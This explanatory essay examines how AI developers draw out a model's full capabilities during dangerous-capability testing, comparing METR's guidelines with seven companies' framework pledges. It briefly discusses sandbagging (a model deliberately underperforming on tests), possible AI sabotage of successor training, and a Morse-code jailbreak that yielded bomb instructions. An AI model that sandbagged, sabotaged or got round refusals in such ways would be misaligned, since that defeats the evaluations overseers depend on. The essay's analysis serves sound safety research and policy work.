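# Company Pledges to Draw Out an AI Model's Full Capabilities Before Judging It Safe

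## What capability elicitation is and why safety decisions depend on it

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. The companies that build the most advanced models do this when they test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. They use the results to decide whether to keep developing the model, whether to release it and what safeguards to add. A model's score depends on the instructions, software and computing time that testers give it, so a poor score may reflect the testing more than the model. Several companies have therefore promised to try hard to draw out their models' capabilities, usually in a safety framework, which is a company's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. A company's elicitation pledge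 is the part of this framework that covers how hard, and by what means, it will try to draw out capabilities.

### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. It starts with a threat, such as the cybersecurity example in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). In that example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The concern is that the model would let this person work as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. The reference attacker is the person or group whose skill and resources the testers try to match. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest threats, because a model that cannot help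 with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Testers can't have amateurs attack a real power station, so they use substitute tasks. In this example, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to use security skills to find a hidden string of characters in a target system. A program can mark these exercises because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

The testers then choose a version of the model, either the one the public will use or a reduced-refusal model, which the company has trained or configured to refuse few or no harmful requests. They also choose a setting, in which the model can work alone, work while a person watches, or help a person do the task through a chat window. The company compares the resulting score with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which it says it needs stronger safeguards. Goemans and colleagues would ideally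 find the score that corresponds to that level by having real non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with only internet search. If non-experts score in the apprentices' range with the model's help, the company must strengthen its safeguards. If they do not, the company can make a safety determination, its formal judgement that the model is below a threshold or otherwise safe enough to develop or deploy. The tests and results usually appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. Sometimes an external evaluator, an organisation outside the developer, runs its own tests or reviews the developer's evidence.

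In an example protocol dated 15 March, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, put numbers to the later steps. METR sorted its tasks by how long they take a person, so that level L holds tasks of between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes. Level 0 runs from one to four minutes and level 6 from 64 to 256 hours. The tester averages the model's success rate within each level, adds up the averages to get an overall L, and converts that into a time horizon in hours:

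H = 4^L / 60

One of METR's sample models succeeds on every task at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none at higher levels. These success rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Before comparing the horizon with a threshold, the tester adjusts it for what more elicitation or further scaling might add later. METR had no thresholds it felt able to defend, but it offered one "very conservative" line. It thought that keeping, using or releasing a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to carry a risk of catastrophe above 0.1%.

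As an invented example, suppose a fault in the testing software halves the sample model's success rate on every task longer than 15 minutes. The sum would fall to 2.64 and the horizon to about 39 minutes, which would put the model below the threshold even though its capabilities had not changed.

### How testers draw a capability out

That result is an example of under-elicitation, which is when testing records less capability than the model has or than a user could draw from it. Testers have six main ways to avoid this. A task in which the model has to find a security flaw in the code of a small web server can illustrate all six.

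Prompting takes the least effort. The testers might rewrite the instructions so that the model first lists every place where the server accepts input from outside. They can also build a better scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A good scaffold might keep notes on the files the model has already read, so that it doesn't lose its place when the code is too long to process at once. Tools let the model do more than read the code. With a command line, for example, it can start the server and send it malformed requests. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of examples, which here might be worked solutions to other vulnerability problems. Test-time compute is the computation a model may use on a task during testing, including longer reasoning and repeated attempts, and the testers could allow twenty tries at the server instead of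 one. Finally, a model with the usual safety training may refuse to look for the flaw at all, so the testers can train it not to refuse before they start.

Goemans and colleagues write that tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning can "dramatically improve" performance on a task. Attackers can use these methods too, though some are harder to get. Anyone with an account can try new prompts, while fine-tuning requires either the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a company service that lets customers train it.

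In guidelines that accompany its protocol, METR (2024) gives three reasons not to test a model exactly as it will ship. First, someone may steal the weights, the company may publish them, or its own employees may modify the model. Second, even if nobody can steal the weights, many users will try different approaches on a widely available model, and it is hard to estimate the most that clever prompting and tooling will achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the company has tweaked the model to fail the test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such gaming harder.

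Elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities. A model that has seen the answers will score well without having the skill, so METR rules out training on solutions to the test tasks. It has testers do their tuning on a separate practice set and run the final test on tasks they didn't use for tuning.

### The inability argument

A company that releases a model because it scored low is relying on an argument that the model is safe, even if nobody has written it down. Engineers in other industries write such arguments down as safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to current models through an "inability argument", a term it credits to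 Clymer and colleagues. The claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans and colleagues add that this must hold without any safeguards. They contrast it with a control argument, which rests on the safeguards, and an argument from trustworthiness, which rests on how the model is disposed to behave. In November 2024 they judged that developers largely relied on inability arguments for the systems of the time.

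Reduced to its bones, the argument runs:

1. The tasks represent the threat.
2. The measured score is close to what a reference attacker could obtain from the model.
3. The score lies below the capability threshold by a sufficient margin.

Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous capability.

An elicitation pledge covers premise 2 but not the other two. A company that pledges to test with the best scaffolds it can find, or on a reduced-refusal model, is promising to bring its own score near the one an attacker would get. It could keep that pledge and still pick tasks that have little to do with the threat, and Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators under commercial pressure may be drawn to tasks the model does badly on. The company could also set the threshold far too high.

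Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other, however. The safety margin is the distance left between measured capability and a threshold to allow for what testing missed, so a company that has tested less thoroughly can in principle compensate with a wider margin. Goemans and colleagues recommend a sufficiently conservative threshold for two such cases. Attackers may know of unpublished enhancements, and a state may hold a private collection of vulnerabilities that would make better training material than anything the evaluators have. This remedy works only if someone can roughly estimate how much the testing missed. METR published a brief research report, alongside its guidelines, on the kind of quantitative research that could inform the size of the margin.

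The testers' effort matters much more for a low score than for a high one. If the model finds the flaw in nine servers out of ten, it has the capability, and a better-equipped attacker would do at least as well. Readers can still question whether the model had memorised the answers, whether the marking was sound and whether the tasks resemble a real attack, but these questions aren't about effort. If the model finds no flaws at all, it may be unable to find them, but it would also score zero if the scaffold cut off the instructions, or if it refused or ran out of time.

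Testers can easily underestimate a model by accident. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed once testers supply better ones. It concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until after release. The testers in that case had missed a way around the model's refusals rather than a skill, but the mistake in both cases is to assume that something doesn't exist because testing didn't find it.

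A low score also benefits the company, since it can then release the model with fewer safeguards. A company that pledges thorough elicitation is therefore promising to work against the result it would prefer. METR's warning signs for evaluators take this incentive into account. Testers have to use some discretion in discarding or repeating faulty runs, and METR treats a significantly lower total score afterward as evidence of gaming.

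Premise 2 probably can't be proved outright, because it is a claim about what other people, using other methods, would fail to find. METR concedes in its protocol that even after some effort, it is unclear whether much stronger capabilities would emerge under different circumstances. But a company can rule out the likely causes of a misleading score. Goemans and colleagues name two. Either the evaluators did not work hard enough, or the model was sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In 2024 they treated sandbagging as hypothetical, and they assumed without support that there are no other important causes.

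### METR's early guidance

METR's elicitation guidelines, also dated 15 March 2024, are an early attempt to describe the work that premise 2 calls for. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what people could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", without requiring the evaluator to do all of that enhancement first. METR advises evaluators to get the basics right, watch how the model fails, and treat each failure according to how easily someone else could fix it.

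Basic elicitation requires some fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason step by step in writing, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long to fit in its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the testers should use the one that scores highest.

Testers then read through the failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" when a small fix would remove it and the same fix would work on nearly any task. Examples include a bug that truncates the instructions and an ethical refusal, which a little fine-tuning would probably remove. Testers should correct spurious failures even in the final test, either by repairing the run or by counting it as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix.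 Testers should make a "good-faith best effort" to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but any that occur in the final test still count as failures. METR also recognises "tradeoffs", where the obvious fix for one task would hurt performance on others. For example, telling an agent to hurry would help if it checks every step until its budget runs out, but would cause careless mistakes on other tasks. Testers may fix such cases during the final test, or work on them in practice and accept the failures that remain.

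Testers can stop practicing when they have dealt with every spurious failure and every major type of failure, or when they have dealt with the five most important causes of failure and new ones keep turning up. They then write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score. METR's protocol summarizes the standard as whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result.

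That question is useful because it can be answered, at least after the fact. The guidelines are weaker on how to sort failures. They leave the sorting to the testers, and a tester who labels a fixable failure "real" lowers the score. METR says that an attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the spurious failures that come from a model's habits, and that these should recur in the same direction. It also suggests that a third party read the transcripts to check how the testers handled each failure. But transcripts record only what the testers did, so a reviewer may learn little from them about a fix that nobody attempted. METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation in this way, and it asked readers to treat the recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

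### Where the pledges came from

The idea of a company safety framework also goes back to METR, which in 2023 was still called ARC Evals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the announcement, dated 19 September 2023 and copied on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "originating and spearheading" the approach. ARC Evals published its own explanation on 26 September, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In *Responsible scaling practices*, a cross-post of the same proposal, it defined such a policy as one that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. A policy of this kind relies heavily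 on testing, because the developer has to know what level its model has reached.

Governments took up the idea the following spring. At the AI summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government published online on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The commitments are voluntary. Developers that had no safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul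 Summit*.

The words "elicit" and "elicitation" do not appear in the Seoul text, based on the unofficial copy dated 22 September 2024 that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The UK government's page lists one later update, on 7 February 2025, whose only stated purpose was to add organisations to the list. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and to monitor how close a model comes to them. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also affirmed internal and external red-teaming, in which testers play the part of an adversary.

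This covers the threshold in premise 3 of the inability argument but leaves out premise 2. A company could run a few weak tests, compare the scores with its thresholds and still comply with the wording. The closest the wording comes to requiring effort is a general commitment to keep investing in risk assessment and to take account of emerging best practice and science. A company could interpret that commitment as including elicitation, but could just as easily decide that it doesn't.

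Some companies have therefore gone beyond what they signed in Seoul by pledging to elicit capabilities thoroughly, but others have not. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, found provisions on elicitation in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered nine more frameworks. Four of them had such a provision (Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) and five did not (Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA). When METR repeated the count in December 2025, after several companies had revised their frameworks, the total was still seven out of twelve.

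## What each company has pledged

METR found this pledge in seven of twelve frameworks, counting any in which the company says it intends to test in a way that draws out the model's full capabilities. That is a low standard, and the pledges that meet it differ in how much they promise. Amazon's is a single sentence that names no method. Anthropic's required its researchers to try to extract dangerous help from a model and show that they couldn't.

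METR quotes all seven clauses in its December 2025 edition, and the table below breaks them down. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and OpenAI has started rewriting its own. The other five companies may also have revised theirs in 2026.

| Company and text | What it commits to | Reference attacker | Model version tested | Means named | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, replaced February 2026) | "Demonstrate" that researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results | Realistic attackers, who may steal the weights or get around refusals | One without safety training or other mechanisms that could hide capabilities | Basic fine-tuning as a minimum; scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting to "consider" | Informal forecasts of later gains |
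| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Evaluations "intended to approximate" full capability | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | One with a negligible rate of safety refusals, at the highest settings | Best available scaffolds; fine-tuning if attackers will have that access | Treats any single result as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (quoted December 2025) | "Seek to equip" the model | None | Not specified | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | Only that this makes a realistic assessment "more likely" |
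| Meta (quoted December 2025) | Prepare a test version that "seeks to account for" attackers' tools | "A particular threat actor" | One prepared with the planned release in mind | Tools and scaffolds in the current ecosystem | None |
| G42 (quoted December 2025) | Evaluations "will incorporate" elicitation | None | Not specified, but testers should overcome refusals | Prompting, fine-tuning and tools | None |
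| Microsoft (quoted December 2025) | Evaluations include "concerted efforts" | The actors in the threat model for each capability | Not specified; may be fine-tuned | Fine-tuning, or prompting and scaffolds, including several agents working together | None |
| Amazon (quoted December 2025) | Process includes "maximal capability evaluations" | None | Not specified | None | None |

### Results, activities and aims

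Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, committed the company to showing that its researchers, given enough resources to extrapolate to a realistic attacker, could not get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks. If it could not show this, Anthropic would treat the model as having passed the capability threshold, bring in stronger safeguards, and test again to check that the model didn't need a still higher level of protection. Anthropic expected that it might have to do this even for models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold, because it could not rule out the risk.

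G42, Microsoft and Amazon each say that their evaluations include some elicitation, so doing any amount of it keeps the promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe an aim, and it is hard to say what would break such a promise other than not trying. A company that sincerely tried to approximate an attacker's results, but used a poor scaffold, would get a misleading score without breaking its promise.

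Anthropic's wording was stronger, but it also left a lot to judgment, including which results were "sufficiently useful" and which attackers were realistic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

The promise also covered only some models. Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, and it moved on to comprehensive testing only if the new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if it showed at least a fourfold gain in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky domains, meaning an improvement as large as the company would get by training the earlier model with four times the computation. It also qualified if six months' worth of new fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If neither applied, Anthropic did not have to test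 the model further, although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it to.

This created a gap because the preliminary tests determined whether the careful elicitation would happen, but the passage on preliminary assessments set no elicitation standard for them. If a model was really five times ahead of its predecessor on this scale, but weak prompting made it look only three times ahead, it would not have undergone comprehensive testing until the six months were up. The time limit was a sensible backstop because it didn't depend on a score.

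### Whom the testers stand in for

How hard a company should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. A criminal group with stolen weights can get much better performance from the same model than a teenager with a chatbot account.

Microsoft says testers should extrapolate from the resources they use for elicitation to those available to the actors in the threat model for each capability. The same model could therefore need more effort in one domain than in another. Presumably, testers would measure how quickly scores rise as they use more resources, then project the trend to the level an attacker could reach. The clause includes no method for making this projection, and one based on two or three small attempts would be unreliable.

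Anthropic told its testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals. It also limited the capabilities that testers had to assume attackers had. The company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic used "widely accessible" to mean techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without extensive custom infrastructure or confidential information. The limit is defensible because no company can test for every secret method, but it means that a low score under this policy is not evidence about what a leading intelligence agency could do.

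OpenAI tailors its effort to the access that it expects attackers to have. It gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release. For a model that customers can reach only through OpenAI's own service, the pledge does not clearly call for fine-tuning on dangerous tasks, even though someone who stole the weights could do it. OpenAI's framework requires appropriate security controls for models that reach its "High" threshold, which could help prevent theft. But that requirement depends on the same capability tests, so if they don't draw out a model's full capabilities, the model could also be easier to steal.

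Meta considers the tools that "a particular threat actor" might use to enhance the model. Its threat scenarios range from small cells of people with low or moderate skills to well-resourced groups of experts. Meta also says it may take into account an attacker's costs and other obstacles, such as access to computing power, restricted materials or laboratories. These obstacles are relevant to risk, but a lack of laboratory space doesn't change what the model can do, and Meta discusses it alongside the preparation of the model for testing. A reader who sees a low risk rating would want to know whether the model performed badly or Meta expected the attacker to be stopped by later obstacles.

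The other three clauses don't mention an attacker. Google DeepMind refers to "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which could include ordinary commercial products as well as an attacker's setup. G42 wants to optimize performance. Amazon wants to find the "outer bounds" of its models' dangerous capabilities. Read literally, Amazon's standard is the most demanding of the seven, because no attacker's budget limits it. In practice, no one can establish the outer bounds of a model's capabilities, and Amazon's clause doesn't specify how close the company will try to get.

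### Refusals

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and G42's framework all address models that refuse test questions. Anthropic promised to test models without safety mechanisms that could obscure their capabilities, such as harmlessness training. OpenAI promises to use a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on its tests for dangerous capabilities, and accepts that this may require a separate variant. G42 says its techniques will overcome refusals but doesn't say how completely.

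OpenAI's version is unusually easy to check. Let s be the share of tasks that the model completes and r the share that it refuses. If removing the refusals would leave the model's other answers unchanged, then the share c that it could complete without them satisfies:

s ≤ c ≤ s + r

Suppose a model faces 100 biology questions. It refuses 60, gets 30 right and gets 10 wrong. Its score is 30%, but its real ability could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and a 50% threshold would fall within that range. If it refused only two questions, refusals would add at most two percentage points of uncertainty. OpenAI could therefore support its promise by publishing the refusal rate, r, for each test. The formula doesn't account for a model that answers vaguely or leaves out a key step without openly refusing. Testers would have to read the answers to catch that.

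The clauses that METR quotes from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't mention refusals. This matters most for Microsoft, which rates a model "low" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it doesn't respond to relevant queries or responds only with public information. Microsoft also promises to maximize the model's performance. That could mean fine-tuning, which would probably remove many refusals. But it could also mean using only better prompts and scaffolds, in which case testers could find that the model still refused and give it the lowest rating.

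### Methods and amounts

Microsoft gives the longest list of methods. Its testers can fine-tune the model on the capability in question, or they can prompt and scaffold it using several agents, automatic prompt optimization and whichever tools and plugins work best. Because these are alternatives, Microsoft could keep its promise without fine-tuning the model. G42 lists prompting, fine-tuning and tools as examples, and adds that models built for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, "may" be tested in that language. This is useful because a model built for Hindi could look less capable than it is if tested only in English. A firm promise would be more useful, but the other six clauses don't include the idea.

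Anthropic said that, at a minimum, it "will perform" basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. Beyond that, it would "consider the possible performance increase" from the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. It could do this by measuring the increase or by estimating it, which takes much less work. The minimum is still valuable because it closely matches the basic fine-tuning that METR asked for in its 2024 guidelines, and it is the only explicit minimum in any of the seven clauses.

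OpenAI promises to use the "best presently-available scaffolds", but the wording leaves unclear to whom they must be available. OpenAI's engineers may have better scaffolds than the public, and a security company may have better scaffolds for finding software flaws than OpenAI does. A strict reading would require OpenAI to search widely and try the strongest candidates, while a looser one would let it use whatever its own testing team already has.

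None of the companies' pledges gives a minimum number of attempts per task, hours of expert work or dollars of computation. OpenAI comes closest on test-time compute by promising to use the "highest-capability tier of system settings", but it doesn't specify how many times the model may try. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does name test-time compute as something to adapt. Under the same clause, one company could spend an afternoon on elicitation and another three months, and both could say they had kept it.

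### What the companies admit they may miss

OpenAI is the frankest about the limits of elicitation. It regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. This is clearly right, and it makes a score just under a threshold a reason for concern. A careful company would leave a safety margin, but the clause doesn't require this or any other response to the problem.

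Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to make informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of comprehensive tests. Anthropic also said it left a safety margin in case someone modified the model through one of its fine-tuning products or stole it in the months after testing. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could restrict further training until stronger safeguards were ready. Anthropic put no number on the margin and conceded that estimating these effects was very difficult given the state of research.

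### The five companies without a clause

Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA all lack an elicitation clause, but the effect differs among them. On METR's reading, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA also have no capability thresholds, so a weak test could not wrongly place a model below one. Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on risks in particular domains than on catastrophes alone. A promise to test harder would still tell the public more about their models, but no rule would tie the results to what the company does next.

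Magic and xAI do have thresholds, and both rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Magic planned to develop detailed dangerous-capability evaluations with expert help before deploying its most advanced coding models. If its models passed certain benchmark scores before those evaluations were ready, it would halt development. The scores therefore determine when the more serious testing must be ready. If Magic ran the benchmark with a poor scaffold, the model would reach those scores late, and the policy, as METR describes it, does not guard against that.

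xAI's best-known numbers measure something else. In the framework that METR examined in December 2025, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. This is a test of how often the model refuses, so a reduced-refusal model would fail it by design. A low answer rate shows that the safeguards worked on the questions xAI asked. It doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and it doesn't show that the safeguards would survive a skilled attempt to get around them. The equivalent of elicitation for such a test would be a promise to try the best available jailbreaks. A second xAI criterion, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a benchmark called MASK, concerns how the model tends to behave and has the same limitation.

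### SaferAI's scores

METR records whether a provision exists but doesn't grade it. Researchers at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

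These scores look very low partly because they compare AI companies with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A more useful figure may be the study's "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. That ceiling was 54%, three times the median. It was lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%, and highest for governance, at 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analyzing AI risks are still being developed.

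The same exercise works for elicitation pledges. A company could take the burden of proof and the assumption of stolen weights from Anthropic's version 2.2, the refusal standard and lower-bound statement from OpenAI, the rule for matching each threat's resources from Microsoft, and the tests in the model's main language from G42. Each has already appeared in a published framework, so it would be hard to call them impractical to write down. The combined pledge would be much stronger than any of the seven, but it would still lack a figure for how much effort to make.

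Stelling and colleagues also criticize discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which they say limit what outsiders can hold companies to. The elicitation clauses contain many of them. Google DeepMind promises "appropriate" scaffolding, Meta "may take into account" an attacker's costs, and Anthropic said it would "consider" some of the likely gains. Some discretion is reasonable when methods change every few months, but a company can use the same words to excuse a decision it made to save time.

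The study scores companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes little would score poorly. It measures whether commitments exist more than how good they are, and the scoring involves judgment. It also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's leading score is for a version the company has since replaced.

Stelling and colleagues find that some commitments appear to have weakened between versions without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell sensible revision from backsliding unless companies publish change logs with reasons. Anthropic publishes one, which makes its elicitation pledge the easiest of the seven to trace.

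### From numbers to "significant effort" at Anthropic

According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original testing method, from version 1.0 (September 2023), included using 1% of compute for elicitation and creating a sixfold buffer as a safety margin for further scaling of the model.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, replaced both figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how scaling and research would affect later results. Anthropic explained that specific methods may become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluations was too immature to say how large the buffer should be.

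Under Anthropic's earlier standard, an auditor with access to the company's records could check whether it had used 1% of compute. But a clever prompt takes almost no compute to run, so a company could meet that target and miss the method that attackers will use. The inability argument requires a score near the one a reference attacker would get, and the later standard is much closer to that. That standard is also much harder to check, because no one has a record of what the attackers will do.

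Version 2.0 also extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months of accumulated improvements to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and on its policy page it gave avoiding "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" as a reason for the change. The company also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance and required an affirmative case that the model was far enough from each threshold.

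The changelog lists no changes to elicitation in the next two versions. Version 2.1 (March 2025) added some capability thresholds and split others. Version 2.2 changed which insiders Anthropic's security had to protect against.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It centers on Risk Reports, which Anthropic will publish every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it is going ahead with them. The closest it comes to an elicitation pledge is one of the general expectations for these reports, in which Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share its findings.

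The wording of that promise is unchanged in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. The main sections and two appendices of that version do not contain the old requirements to test without safety mechanisms, perform basic fine-tuning or simulate a realistic attacker. The changelog for versions 3.1 to 3.4 lists no changes to elicitation. Anthropic may still run these tests, but its policy no longer requires them.

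Anthropic says it rewrote its policy because of a collective action problem. The earlier version committed it to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

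This argument concerns pauses and expensive safeguards, and it applies poorly to elicitation. Thorough testing takes staff and time, but a company can do it without waiting for its rivals, and it learns more about its own product. A stronger explanation appears elsewhere in the policy, where Anthropic says that it can't presently specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it prefers to ask for a strong argument that the model is safe. It acknowledges that this flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. But even without naming specific evaluations, Anthropic could have kept the requirement to test a version of the model that refuses less.

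How much the loss matters depends on the threat. For chemical and biological weapons that are not novel, Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its existing protections. Under version 2.2, a model that scored low enough could have been released with lighter safeguards. A low score no longer has that effect, so Anthropic should be less tempted to stop testing early.

Low scores still matter elsewhere in the policy. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. Anthropic recommends that developers argue their systems will not do this, and says the case may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Arguing that a system is unable to commit sabotage requires good elicitation as much as the old tests did.

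A model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable", which can trigger external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and can make Anthropic's commitments about competitors apply. As of version 3.4, a model can cross that threshold in two ways. Anthropic may find that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Or it may observe or expect AI progress at double its earlier rate, with AI's own contribution as a plausible cause. The first finding depends on how skillfully the test is set up, including the tools, instructions and time the models receive, whereas an observed change in the pace of progress does not.

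Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on disclosure than on prescribed testing. Each Risk Report must include capability evaluations of the models it covers and the results of those evaluations. This could let readers judge the company's effort at elicitation, but the list of required contents doesn't mention elicitation methods. Anthropic could satisfy it with a table of scores and little about how it obtained them.

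### OpenAI's narrower promise and unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's pledge has also changed, though less. In the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework, the company promised to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for the particular misuse being evaluated, as well as base models with tailored prompts. In version 2, from April 2025, fine-tuning appears only as an example of what to do if the company plans to release a model's weights.

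The change matters because removing refusals gets a model to share what it already knows, while further training on a task, such as finding flaws in industrial control software, may also make the model better at it. OpenAI could defend the narrower promise by arguing that outsiders can't train a model they can reach only through its service. METR quotes OpenAI as saying that the framework applies again if the company significantly changes how an existing model is deployed, such as by enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and its earlier report no longer fits. That leaves theft as the main case in which an attacker could have more access than the testers assumed.

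OpenAI is working on a third edition of its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting it after a new model, Astra, had come near the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The breach occurred in July at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI judged Astra without waiting for the new text. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that further evidence and evaluations had convinced it that the model met the Critical threshold under the Preparedness Framework. It said Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. The condition about tools and access is an elicitation assumption, since a tester who withheld them might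 have put the model in a lower category.

By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and then to release. It also demanded stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and monitored its most advanced models in most settings. These changes could make OpenAI less dependent on low capability scores, because monitoring and containment are meant to work even when a model is dangerous. A safety case based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities would still need the kind of testing that version 2 describes. No new edition of the framework seems to have appeared by then, so the April 2025 clause is probably still OpenAI's latest published pledge on elicitation.

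## How much effort counts as enough

None of the seven elicitation clauses that METR quotes in its December 2025 edition contains the words "best effort", though METR used the phrase in its own 2024 guidelines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires "best efforts", but for some of the monitoring after a model's release, not for elicitation.

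The companies' clauses and the Code imply five standards. Testers might have to try sincerely, complete a fixed list of techniques, match a reference attacker, use the state of the art, or find the most the model can do. Most clauses mix two or more of these. OpenAI's, for example, combines matching an attacker with using the best available scaffolds. The differences matter because two companies could test the same model, each keep its own pledge, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is safe.

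### The five standards

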